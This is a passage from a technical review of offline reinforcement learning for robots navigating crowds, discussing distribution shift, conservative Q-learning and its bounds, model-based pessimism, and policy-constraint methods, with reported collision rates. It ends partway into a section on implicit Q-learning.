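Ross and colleagues addressed this problem with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned policy drives, an expert says what they would have done in each state it reaches, and those answers join the training data. The extra cost is then about $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to that cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On an empty stretch of floor, $u$ is small because the expert just steers back. It may not be small half a metre from an oncoming pedestrian, who at normal walking pace covers about a third of a metre in each quarter-second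 time step. DAgger also requires the half-trained policy to drive among people, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

Offline reinforcement learning also learns from rewards, but this does not remove distribution shift and can make it worse. A policy that improves on the operator will usually visit different states, and the more it improves, the more those states may differ. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) gives the example of a simulated robot that learned to run from recordings of random movements. It adds that an agent most easily reaches states unlike those in the data when a single policy produced all the data. This was the case for Zhou and colleagues, whose data all came from ORCA.

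### A different crowd

Even a policy with accurate values for every state and action in the training crowd can fail in another crowd. The new crowd may produce states that the data doesn't contain, such as a person running at the robot or more people close to it than in training. People may also behave differently in states that the data does contain. Two walkers who won't make room for the robot can have the same positions and velocities as two who will, so the same state can lead to a different next state than it did in training.

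Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured several of these changes in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*. They trained their policy online, over 20 million simulator steps, so the robot could try any velocity and see what happened. Their results therefore show how a changed crowd affects a policy that did not have to learn from a fixed set of recordings.

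The training crowd consisted of 20 pedestrians in a square 12 metres across. They steered by ORCA and ignored the robot. At each step a neural network forecast where each person would be over the next five steps, and a second procedure estimated how far wrong each forecast might be. This procedure, *adaptive conformal inference*, draws a circle around the forecast position and adjusts its radius $\hat{\delta}$ as results come in:

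$$\hat{\delta} \leftarrow \hat{\delta} + \kappa\,(\mathrm{err} - 0.1)$$

The term err is 1 if the person ended up outside the circle (a miss) and 0 if they ended up inside (a hit). With a step size $\kappa$ of 0.1, each miss enlarges the radius by nine centimetres and each hit shrinks it by one. The radius settles where hits outnumber misses nine to one, which is 90% coverage. Yao and colleagues ran three step sizes at once and favoured whichever had recently done best. When they checked the circles, 90% to 92% contained the person.

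The policy received the forecasts and radii as part of its state. Training also added up how far the robot intruded into the circles for the next two steps and into a 25-centimetre margin around each person's current position, and kept the average total per crossing near a set limit.

The robot reached its goal in 96.93% of crossings in the crowd it had trained in. Yao and colleagues then changed the crowd in three ways. The success rate was 87.17% when one pedestrian in five could move at up to two metres per second, 98.96% when pedestrians followed the social force model instead of ORCA, and 94.13% when people walked in tight groups. The table gives collision rates. The learned methods' figures are averages over three training runs, each with 1,250 test crossings.

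| Controller | Training crowd | Rushing pedestrians | Social-force pedestrians | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.9% | 12.8% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Uncertainty as an input, no limit on intrusions | 5.9% | 23.0% | 2.6% | 16.9% |
| Neither | 7.3% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 28.9% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 13.8% | 26.7% | 7.5% | 18.1% |
| ORCA | 27.5% | 35.0% | 4.9% | 46.7% |

The full method had the lowest collision rate in all four crowds, but rushing pedestrians still made its collisions more than four times as frequent. The version with neither addition started with a much higher collision rate, which rushing pedestrians raised by a factor of three and a half. The method therefore made the robot safer among rushing pedestrians but did not reduce the relative increase in collisions they caused. Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable, since the rushing pedestrians could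 move at twice the robot's top speed.

Its advantage is clearer among groups, where its collision rate doubled while the rate for the version with neither addition quadrupled. The results of Liu and colleagues' method varied widely there between training runs, so its 18.1% figure is unreliable.

Social-force pedestrians were easier for every controller in the table than the ORCA pedestrians used in training. In Yao and colleagues' plots, the ORCA pedestrians turn more sharply and pass closer to one another. A shift can therefore make the task easier, so a good score in a new crowd proves little unless that crowd is at least as hard as the training crowd.

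Most of the improvement came from the limit on intrusions. In the training crowd, giving the policy the uncertainty estimates cut collisions from 7.3% to 5.9% of crossings, and adding the limit cut them to 2.9%. The choice of forecaster made little difference. A version that assumed everyone would keep their current velocity collided in 3.7% of crossings in the training crowd and did about as well as the neural forecaster in the other crowds.

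The safer robot was slower. Its average successful crossing took 17.5 seconds, compared with 12.9 for the version with neither addition, and its paths were about a quarter longer. When Yao and colleagues tripled the limit, the crossing time fell from 18.5 to 13.0 seconds and collisions rose from 2.8% to 6.2%. The robot moved cautiously because training penalised it for getting in people's way, not because of value pessimism.

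The uncertainty estimates also lag, because a circle grows only after a forecast has failed. It is therefore too small when a pedestrian unexpectedly turns towards the robot. In the example that Yao and colleagues plot, the circles were also too small when the pedestrian first came into view. Coverage of 90% is an average over time, and the misses may well occur when an accurate estimate matters most.

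### Pedestrians who stop making room

The largest failure came from a change in how people react to the robot. Yao and colleagues trained a second set of policies among pedestrians who avoided the robot, then tested both sets in both kinds of crowd. These are the collision rates:

| Tested among | Trained among pedestrians who ignore the robot | Trained among pedestrians who avoid it |
|---|---|---|
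| Pedestrians who ignore the robot | 2.9% | 49.5% |
| Pedestrians who avoid the robot | 0.1% | 0.9% |

One policy collided in fewer than 1% of crossings when pedestrians made room for the robot, but in half of crossings when they stopped doing so. The policy used the full method, including uncertainty estimates and a limit on intrusions, but neither prevented the collisions. The uncertainty estimates are based on how people have been moving, so a pedestrian who walks as forecast gets a small uncertainty circle whether or not they would step aside for a robot. The limit on intrusions applied only during training, when the pedestrians themselves kept out of the robot's way.

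In 2026, Wang and colleagues' policies showed the same pattern on a smaller scale when they moved between replayed and social-force pedestrians. Both results favour training among people who ignore the robot, but the crowds in both were fairly sparse. Yao and colleagues' simulator held about one person per seven square metres, far fewer than in Trautman's dining hall at its fullest. They did not vary the number of people, so their results are little help in judging whether such a policy would get through a crowd where it needs people to make room.

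Yao and colleagues also tested the policy trained among indifferent pedestrians on a small wheeled robot on an outdoor terrace, with no further training. The robot detected people with a laser scanner that refreshed about six times a second. When a person walked around and around the robot, the forecasts failed and the uncertainty circles grew. When the person then stood still, the circles shrank to almost nothing within about three seconds. The robot slowed for someone crossing its path and passed behind them, and it reached its goal through a dense group. Yao and colleagues don't report the number of trials or failures, and they didn't run another method for comparison. The runs show that the system works on inexpensive hardware, but they can't confirm the collision rates from the simulator.

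### Why handling unseen actions is not enough

Suppose an offline method handled unseen actions perfectly, by learning the exact value of every recorded action and never choosing any other. In the recordings, going through the gap ended in a collision one time in ten, so its value is about 0.57 and the robot prefers it to waiting, at 0.48. In a new building where people are in more of a hurry, going through ends in a collision half the time, and its true value falls to about 0.22. The robot still goes through, because the positions and velocities match the recordings and its estimate is still 0.57.

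Value pessimism does not help here, because a method such as conservative Q-learning lowers the values of unseen actions and would not lower the value of this one, which appears often in the data.

Keeping to recorded actions tends to keep the robot near recorded states. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a finite problem with no randomness, their method of learning only from recorded actions does at least as well as the logging policy from any recorded state. The proof relies on a recorded action from a recorded state always leading to the same next state, which is not true among pedestrians. The robot controls its own position and velocity, but the rest of the state depends on where other people decide to walk, so an ordinary action can lead to an arrangement of people that nobody recorded. The algorithm corrected for unseen actions only at recorded states, so in a new state the network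 has to extrapolate those corrections too.

Developers cannot rely on the recordings to reveal these failures before deployment. *Off-policy evaluation* uses recorded data to estimate how well a new policy would perform, but Bozkurt and colleagues warned in 2026 that such estimates are generally too unreliable to decide which policy to deploy, mainly because distribution shift affects them too. A changed crowd poses a more basic problem, because the recordings contain no information about how the new pedestrians will behave.

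## Lowering the estimated value of actions the data do not support

An offline algorithm overestimates the value of some actions that are missing from its data, and it can't try them to discover the mistake. One remedy is to lower the estimates for those actions until the robot stops choosing them. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) does this by adding one term to the quantity that training minimises. The method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), needs only about 20 lines of code on top of a standard algorithm. At least three groups have since tested it in crowd simulators. With a handwritten reward and no additions to the method, the simulated robots collided in 18% to 67% of crossings.

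### One update, step by step

Standard training moves each estimate towards the target that the Bellman equation gives for a recorded transition. The *Bellman loss* measures how far the estimates still are from those targets:

$$L_{\text{Bellman}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right], \qquad y = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

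Here $D$ is the dataset, $\pi$ is the current policy, and the algorithm computes the target $y$ using the estimates from the previous round. The loss is computed only on recorded actions, so the estimated value of an unrecorded action can be anything without increasing the loss, and that value still enters the targets of other states through $y$.

CQL adds a penalty:

$$L_{\text{CQL}} = L_{\text{Bellman}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \hat{\beta}(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\right]$$

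Here $\hat{\beta}(a\mid s)$ is how often the logging policy took action $a$ in state $s$. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so it is high whenever any action has a high value, recorded or not. The second sum is the average value of the actions the logging policy took. Training shrinks the difference between the two by lowering the highest values and raising those of recorded actions. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this difference counts relative to the Bellman loss, and with $\alpha = 0$ the method is ordinary Q-learning.

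Suppose that the network currently values slowing down in front of the two walkers at 0.5, veering aside at 0.4 and entering the gap at 0.9. The 0.9 must be a mistake, because going through is worth only 0.66 even if it never ends in a collision. In the recordings, the operator slowed down 60% of the time in such states, veered 40% of the time and never entered the gap. The gradient of the penalty for each action, leaving out the factor $\alpha$, is

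$$\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}} - \hat{\beta}(a\mid s)$$

The first part is the action's exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is 5.60 here. Training moves each value against its gradient. The last two rows of the table show the values after one and two steps of half the gradient, leaving out the Bellman loss for now.

| | Slow down | Veer | Enter the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
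| Q-value | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Share of the exponentials | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Frequency in the data | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Gradient of the penalty | −0.31 | −0.13 | +0.44 |
| Q-value after one step | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Q-value after two steps | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

After two steps, slowing down has the highest value and the robot no longer enters the gap. The penalty has also raised the two recorded values above where they started, and the Bellman loss now pulls them back towards their targets. With a separate table entry for every action and the targets held fixed, the two forces balance where

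$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{p(a\mid s)}{\hat{\beta}(a\mid s)}\right)$$

and $p$ is the share of the exponentials. An action that the operator took often ends up at most $\alpha$ above its target. One that the operator took rarely can end up far below it, because the fraction has a small number underneath. For an action that nobody recorded there is no balance, since no target pulls it back, and in a table its value would go on falling for ever, though more and more slowly. In a neural network the actions share weights, which limits the fall in a way that is hard to predict.

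The penalty has no term for pedestrians or distances. CQL would have lowered the value of slowing down in the same way if that had been the action missing from the data.

### What the lower bound covers

The main theorem of Kumar and colleagues concerns the value of a state, meaning the average Q-value of the actions that the policy would take there. With high probability, and for every recorded state,

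$$\hat{V}^{\pi}(s) \le V^{\pi}(s)$$

where the left side is CQL's estimate and the right side is the reward that the policy would really collect on average. The estimate falls further below the truth the more the policy departs from the recorded behaviour. If the policy copies the recordings exactly, the penalty takes nothing off.

The theorem requires bounded rewards and an $\alpha$ above a threshold that rises as the data get thinner. The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that every action has some chance of appearing in every recorded state. The operator in the example breaks this assumption by never entering the gap, and ORCA breaks it almost everywhere, even with added noise. The basic result is for a table of values. Kumar and colleagues extended it to neural networks, but only by treating the networks in an idealised form. For the full algorithm, which updates the policy during training,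 the result also requires the policy to change slowly.

Even when the conditions hold, the bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, not to each action. Kumar and colleagues point out that CQL may overestimate actions that are common in the data. In the balance equation, the overestimate can be as much as $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimated value of a common but risky pass through the gap could be 0.1 too high, the same increase as if the chance of a collision fell by 11 percentage points.

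A lower bound on expected reward does very little to limit collisions, because the reward adds arrivals, delays and collisions into one number. With the reward and times used so far, a robot that always waits never hits anybody and earns 0.48, the same as a robot that always goes through and hits somebody one time in five. The two policies have the same value in the theorem, so a guarantee of at least 0.48 could apply to either. To bound the probability of a collision, an algorithm would have to estimate it separately and err on the high side.

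Kumar and colleagues also proved a result that looks more useful near people. With high probability, the policy that CQL finds earns at least as much as the logging policy, minus an error term. If the logging policy drove safely and the reward reflected that, much of that safety should carry over. But the error term shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to each state, and in a crowd the same arrangement of people hardly ever occurs twice. If each arrangement counts as a separate state, almost every state has a single visit, and recording more hours adds new states instead of reducing the error in the old ones. A neural network can generalise between similar states, but the policy's quality then depends on how well it does so, which the theorem doesn't cover.

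The lowered value estimates apply to the crowd in the recordings, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may still reach unfamiliar states when it is in use.

### A recorded risk against an unrecorded stop

Suppose the operator always drove through the gap, and this ended in a collision 30% of the time. Going through is then worth 0.39 and waiting 0.48, so waiting is better even under a reward that tolerates a good deal of risk. But because the recordings contain no example of waiting, CQL lowers the estimated value of waiting at every update, while keeping its estimate for going through close to the true value. As a result, the robot goes through. A higher $\alpha$ or a larger dataset from the same operator makes this more certain.

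A few recorded stops are not enough to change the outcome. Say the operator waited in a fraction $b$ of these states, and that the algorithm knows the true value of both choices exactly. By the balance equation, the robot is indifferent between them when

$$\frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{1-b} = \frac{2\Delta}{\alpha}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true advantage of waiting, here 0.09. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the solution is about 0.31. The operator would have to wait in nearly a third of the recorded encounters before CQL preferred waiting, although it has no uncertainty left to be pessimistic about. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the fraction falls to about 5%. The calculation treats one state in isolation and ignores the other velocities, so the percentages are only illustrative. They do show that CQL penalises an action for being rare, which is not the same as penalising it for being uncertain.

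This matters most for emergency stops. A good operator rarely needs one, so the recordings contain few of them, and the method lowers the estimated value of the action a robot most needs when something goes wrong.

Value pessimism preserves the operator's habits in the recordings, whether or not those habits are careful. If the operator always waited, the robot would also wait, even when the gap was wide and nobody was nearby.

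### Pessimism through a learned model

CQL compares actions in the recorded states. Other methods first train a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, then train the policy by trial and error inside that model. For a crowd, the model would predict where everyone will be a quarter of a second after the robot moves. The policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by driving at full speed because the model wrongly predicts that people will move out of the way.

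Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, dealt with this by reducing the reward wherever the model is likely to be wrong:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's expected reward in the penalised model is no higher than its expected reward in the real environment, provided that $u$ is at least as large as the model's actual error for every state and action. Nobody can check this condition from the recordings, because the errors that matter are for states and actions the recordings don't cover. In their experiments, they used a rule of thumb for $u$. Like CQL's theorem, theirs is about expected reward and does not directly limit collisions.

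*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides all combinations of state and action into known ones, where it can guarantee that the model's predicted probabilities are within a tolerance of the real ones, and unknown ones. An unknown combination sends the simulated robot to an extra state called HALT, which it never leaves and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty because it lets a policy briefly enter unfamiliar states and then return to familiar ones.

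MOReL's guarantee is also about expected reward, and it is only approximate. A policy may do worse in reality than in the pessimistic model by an amount that includes

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is now the tolerance for the model's error and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With a discount of 0.974 per quarter-second step and a largest reward of 1, a tolerance of 1% gives about 29. No crossing can be worth more than 1, so a bound this loose says nothing. Bounds of this kind are usually far more pessimistic than what happens in practice, but the theorem can't be the reason to trust such a robot near people.

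These methods have an advantage over CQL in how they value stopping. Yu and colleagues designed their penalty to increase with the model's estimated error, so an action doesn't incur a large penalty merely because it is missing from the data. The robot's own motion when it stops is easy to predict. If nearby pedestrians ignore the robot, the model can predict the result of an unrecorded stop quite accurately, and the stop keeps most of its value. If they react to the robot, the model must also predict how they behave around one that has just stopped, which it can't learn from recordings without stops.

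If the detector classifies the stop as unknown, the size of the penalty $\kappa$ becomes a safety problem. Kidambi and colleagues set $\kappa$ to the largest reward in their main theorem. In the hall, HALT would then have a value of $-1/(1-0.974)$, or about −38, while a collision has a reward of −0.25. The best policy in such a model would choose a certain collision over an unrecorded stop, as long as the detector classified the collision as known.

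*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder version, in which an unknown combination ends the simulated run with no further reward. The unknown stop is then worth about zero, and going through the gap is worth more until the chance of a collision reaches about three in four.

### An uncertainty penalty among unpredictable people

A model may predict pedestrians poorly because it was trained on too few examples of a situation, or because people do different things in the same situation. For example, if half the people at a doorway turn left and half turn right, and the dataset already contains thousands of each, more data would not make the next person easier to predict.

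According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MOPO-style methods typically measure uncertainty by how much several separately trained models disagree. This measure includes only the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. At the doorway, the models would agree that the walker is equally likely to go left or right, so the penalty would be close to zero and the robot could drive straight at the spot where the walker has to choose.

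According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the penalty MOPO itself uses in practice is the largest standard deviation that any of its models predicts. Because the walker can choose freely, that standard deviation is large however much data there is. A robot trained with this penalty would lose reward at the doorway even though the recordings cover it thoroughly.

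This second version may bring the robot closer to unpredictable people instead of keeping it away from them. If the pedestrians ignore the robot, as in Zhou and colleagues' data, their movements are equally uncertain whatever the robot does. The penalty then applies for every moment the robot spends among people, so the robot reduces the total by leaving sooner.

In the hall, a penalty of 0.01 per quarter-second step lowers the estimated value of going straight through by about 0.13 and of waiting by about 0.20, after discounting. Without the penalty, going through was the better choice up to a collision risk of 20%. The penalty raises that limit to 31%, partly because a collision ends the crossing and so ends the penalties. These figures are based on constant uncertainty throughout, although it would probably drop once the two walkers had gone past.

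The penalty would encourage the robot to keep its distance if approaching people made them harder to predict, for example because some step aside and others stop in front of it. A model could learn this only from recordings of people reacting to a robot. Neither version would detect that a crowd has stopped making room, since all the models learned from the same people and would make the same wrong forecast. Yu et al. and Kidambi et al. tested their methods on simulated bodies that run and hop, whose next state depends mostly on their own movement, so the results are weak evidence about how either penalty would work in a crowd.

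### Too much pessimism

In 2020 CQL was a large improvement over earlier methods. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a medium-sized maze by combining pieces of recorded routes. CQL scored 61 out of 100, while behaviour cloning and the four other methods tested scored zero. Other methods have since overtaken it. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) compares nine methods on 15 datasets of simulated running and hopping, scored so that 100 is roughly expert level. CQL averaged 67, ahead of only behaviour cloning at 50, and Kim and Oh's own method averaged 83.

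Kim and Oh blame part of this on excessive pessimism. CQL can lower the estimated value of useful actions along with harmful ones, especially in states that the data cover thinly, and the policy then does little more than repeat what the logging policy did. This fits one of their results, on medium-quality recordings of the one-legged Hopper, where CQL scored 53, plain behaviour cloning 54 and their own method almost 100. CQL was also very sensitive to $\alpha$, and small values could be as damaging as large ones.

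*Conservative Peng's Q(λ)* keeps CQL's penalty but changes the target in the Bellman loss. The new target follows the recording for up to five steps, adds up the rewards the robot received, and blends these with value estimates, whereas the original target relies on an estimate after one step. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the recording gets. In the idealised analysis, the resulting values are those of a mixed policy that follows the logging policy with probability $\lambda$ and the learned policy otherwise. Estimates for unrecorded actions then have less influence on the targets, so a smaller penalty weight $\alpha$ is enough to control them.

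They also derived an upper limit on how far the mixed policy can fall short of the best possible one. One part of this limit grows with $\alpha$ and with how far the learned policy strays from the recordings, and the other grows with $\lambda$ and with the distance between the logging policy and the best policy. Giving the recordings more weight therefore helps if the operator drove well but hurts otherwise. Kim and Oh acknowledge that performance may drop on low-quality data.

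For a robot moving through a crowd, five steps take about 1.25 seconds, so a recorded collision would directly affect the estimated values of the moves just before it, which might help the robot learn what leads to collisions. But Kim and Oh did not test their method among pedestrians, and a dataset in which a quarter of the crossings end in a collision may be the kind of low-quality data they warn about. A better score would not by itself show that the robot drives more carefully, because the score in all of these benchmarks is the reward.

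### Plain CQL in crowd simulators

In *Risk-Sensitive Mobile Robot Navigation in Crowded Environment via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wu, Wang and colleagues trained CQL on 500 crossings in which ORCA steered the robot among four pedestrians who reacted to it. The policy chose from 81 velocities, and $\alpha$ was set to 0.1. They also tried two versions of the *encoder*, the part of the network that summarizes the list of people for choosing an action. One weights each person by importance (attention), and the other treats the people and the robot as a connected graph.

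The table lists their results alongside two later ones, leaving out any additions the researchers made to CQL. Each result comes from 500 test crossings.

| Test | Pedestrians | Logging policy or data: collided | CQL: collided | CQL: ran out of time | CQL: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (2023), attention encoder | 4, react to the robot | not reported | 18% | 2% | 13.4 s |
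| Wu and colleagues (2023), graph encoder | 4, react to the robot | not reported | 67% | 0% | 8.3 s |
| Su and colleagues (2025) | 5, ignore the robot | 38.8% | 36.0% | about 1% | 13.4 s |
| Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), handwritten reward | 6, reaction not stated | 23.6% | 63.6% | 0% | 11.1 s |

The crowds, rewards and datasets differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. CQL did not come close to an acceptable collision rate for a corridor in any of them. In Chen, Fu and colleagues' test, CQL collided far more often than the robot in its training data and reached the goal in only 36.4% of crossings, compared with 76.2% in the data. The theorem about doing at least as well as the logging policy evidently did not prevent this.

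When explaining their results, all three groups call CQL, or one version of it, conservative, but the word fits some of the evidence much better than the rest.

Wu and colleagues call the attention version relatively conservative and the graph version aggressive. Both were trained on the same data with the same penalty and $\alpha$, so the strength of the pessimism can't explain the difference. The graph version hardly avoided anyone. The crossing is about eight metres long and the preferred speed averages one metre per second, so the graph version's time of 8.3 seconds is close to the time needed to drive straight across without slowing down.

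Wu and colleagues suggest that the attention encoder did better because it describes the scene from the robot's point of view, which reduces the variety of inputs to learn and therefore the distribution shift. This is plausible, but the two encoders also differ in structure and settings. A fairer test would give both the same robot-centred input. Chance in training may also have affected the results. When Wu and colleagues combined four attention networks initialized with different random values, collisions fell from 18% to 12%, which suggests that a sizeable share of the errors were specific to individual networks.

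In the same simulator, Wu and colleagues set up a hand-built controller that moves cautiously without learning or using Q-values. It follows a social-force rule with strong repulsion from people and a weak pull towards the goal. It collided in none of the 500 crossings and took 18.4 seconds on average.

Su and colleagues wrote that CQL suffers from "short-term conservatism" and tends to keep further away from crowds, which lengthens its route. CQL did take longer than ORCA (13.4 seconds against 11.75), but they based the remark about distance on example paths and did not report measured distances. A robot that keeps well away from people should also collide less, but the difference between the collision rates, 36.0% and 38.8%, is small enough to arise by chance more than one time in three. CQL's values include rewards all the way to the goal, and Su and colleagues used a discount factor of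 0.99, so the method is not short-sighted by design.

Another doubt about this row is that Su and colleagues cite the paper that introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), a different algorithm, for their CQL baseline. This may be a slip in the reference list, but it is unclear from the text which algorithm they ran. If it was IQL, the 36% is not evidence about CQL.

Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute their 63.6% to the "inherent conservativeness" of CQL and a biased handwritten reward. But conservativeness can't describe how the robot drove, because an overcautious robot would run out of time and this one never did. Its successful crossings were also slightly faster than those in the data, although that average excludes crossings that ended in a collision, which may well have been harder. In the same experiments, TD3+BC, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, was overcautious with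 one of the rewards. It ran out of time in 30.8% of crossings, took 16.7 seconds when it succeeded and collided in 7.0%.

The explanation is more believable as a statement about values. If the logging policy seldom braked or turned sharply, CQL would have lowered the estimated values of those actions, and the robot would have driven on into people. The reward clearly mattered as well. With three other rewards that Chen, Fu and colleagues learned from comparisons between recorded paths, CQL collided in 17.4%, 13.8% and 4.6% of crossings on the same data. The handwritten reward can't be the whole cause either, because IQL collided in only 6.2% of crossings with the same reward and data. The failure came from some interaction between CQL and the handwritten reward.

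One possible explanation is the scale of the reward. CQL's penalty is in the same units as the reward, so an $\alpha$ that suits one reward may be far too strong or too weak for another. For example, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 is two fifths of a collision penalty of 0.25. If a learned reward is larger at each step, the same $\alpha$ has less influence, and CQL unintentionally becomes less pessimistic. Chen, Fu and colleagues report neither $\alpha$ nor the size of their learned rewards, so this remains a guess, though it fits Kim and Oh's finding that CQL is very sensitive to $\alpha$.

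None of the three groups ran a direct test, which would keep the data and reward fixed, vary only $\alpha$, and record collisions, timeouts and distances to people, ideally with several training runs for each setting. Such a test would show whether more pessimism makes a crowd robot stay farther from people, as the word "conservative" suggests, or only makes it drive more like the robot in the recordings.

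## Keeping the policy close to recorded actions

CQL lets the policy choose any action but discourages unrecorded ones by penalising high estimates of their value. A second family of methods restricts the policy to actions like those in the recordings. Behaviour cloning, the crudest way to do this, copies all the recorded actions, including the mistakes. The methods in this family instead use the rewards to decide which recorded actions to copy.

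### Candidates from a model of the operator

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) in 2019 as their remedy for extrapolation error. It first trains a generative model, a network that produces random actions of the kind the logging policy took in a given state. To choose a move, the robot draws ten candidates $a_i$ from this model. A second network $\xi$ shifts each candidate by at most $\Phi$, and the robot takes the one with the highest Q-value:

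$$\pi(s) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a_i + \xi(s,a_i)} Q\big(s,\ a_i + \xi(s,a_i)\big), \qquad |\xi| \le \Phi,\quad i = 1,\dots,10$$

BCQ reduces to behaviour cloning with one candidate action and no shift, and to ordinary Q-learning, including its overestimates, with unlimited candidates and shifts. When Fujimoto and colleagues raised $\Phi$, the limit on the shift, on expert recordings, performance dropped and the value estimates became unstable. BCQ also trains two Q-networks and weights the lower estimate by three quarters and the higher by one quarter in its targets, which makes the targets somewhat pessimistic where the two networks disagree.

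BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the logging policy on all four kinds of data from simulated walking and running. In one of the four, an expert acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this demonstrator because it could separate good actions from bad ones. Plain cloning did best on clean expert data, which had no bad actions to filter out.

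Drawing only ten candidates often leaves out rare actions. If the operator waited in 5% of encounters like the one in the hall, at least one of the ten candidates will be to wait in only 40% of the robot's decisions. In the other 60%, the robot can't choose to wait, however high the Q-value of waiting.

### A cloning term in the objective

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the generative model. They started from TD3, an online algorithm whose policy network learns to output the action with the highest Q-value, and subtracted the squared distance to the recorded action:

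$$\pi = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)|}$$

Dividing by the average Q-value keeps the balance independent of the reward's scale. The chosen value of $\alpha$ was 2.5. Values of 2 and 3 worked equally well, but performance began to fall on some tasks at 1 (closer to cloning) and at 4 (closer to plain TD3). The only other change to TD3 was to rescale the state inputs. The result, TD3+BC, scored 979 in total on 15 datasets of simulated running and hopping, compared with 764 for CQL, and trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took more than four hours. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) called it a de facto standard baseline and extended it into ReBRAC.

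The cloning term may be too weak in a crowd. If the average Q-value is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 5. With velocities in metres per second, an overestimate of 0.24, as in the earlier example with 76 unseen actions, then outweighs the penalty for departing from the recorded velocity by up to $\sqrt{5 \times 0.24}$, or about 1.1 metres per second. That is more than the difference between standing still and driving at normal speed.

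Fujimoto and Gu also found that when they ran a finished policy ten times, its worst run was often far below its average. This happened with all the offline methods they examined, including their own, but not with TD3 trained online. They suspect that distribution shift is the cause, and they question whether offline methods are ready for uses where safety matters. Average scores can hide these bad runs, in which a robot in a corridor could hurt someone.

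### Latent policies

A *latent policy* doesn't output a velocity directly. It outputs a code, and a separate network trained on the recordings turns the code into a velocity. In 2023, Matsumoto and Kurazume, in *Mobile Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments by Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at Kyushu University with a *flow model* as the second network. A flow model passes a random number $z_0$, drawn from a normal distribution, through a chain of invertible steps $f_1,\dots,f_K$ until it becomes an action $a$. Because every step is invertible, the probability of any action can be calculated exactly:

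$$\log p(a) = \log p(z_0) - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\left|\det \frac{df_i}{dz_{i-1}}\right|$$

The algorithm first trains the flow model to give the recorded actions a high probability. It then freezes the flow model and trains the latent policy to pick codes that lead to valuable actions. For each state, the flow model generates a random action, the algorithm estimates the action's value $W$, and the latent policy moves towards that action in proportion to $W$.

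Matsumoto and Kurazume recorded 2,000 crossings by ORCA among five simulated pedestrians and tested each policy on 500 crossings.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy with flow model | 57.0% | 42.8% | 12.2 s |
| Behaviour cloning | 48.4% | 51.6% | 12.0 s |
| Flow model alone (cloning) | 42.2% | 57.8% | 12.2 s |
| TD3+BC | 26.8% | 68.4% | 10.9 s |

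The rewards helped, since the share of crossings with a collision was 15 percentage points lower for the latent policy than for the flow model it was built on. But Matsumoto and Kurazume call the performance insufficient. They do not report how often ORCA collided in the recordings, so the table can't show whether any method improved on it.

The weighting may be one reason the gain was not larger. An action valued at 0.57 gets only 1.2 times the weight of one valued at 0.48, so the policy learns something close to the average of the flow model's actions. Computing the estimate $W$ also requires the state that follows the generated action. The recordings generally lack that state, and the paper does not explain where it comes from. TD3+BC drove fastest and collided most, as would be expected if its cloning term were weak. On Chen, Fu and colleagues' data, though, TD3+BC was overcautious with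 one reward, so its behaviour depends heavily on the set-up.

### The three losses of implicit Q-learning

BCQ, TD3+BC and the latent policy all estimate values for actions that a network proposes, and some of those actions may not be in the data. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, removed this step. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values from recorded actions alone, using two networks. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the value of an action, and $V(s)$ estimates the value of a state if the robot picks one of the better recorded actions there. The first loss trains $V$:

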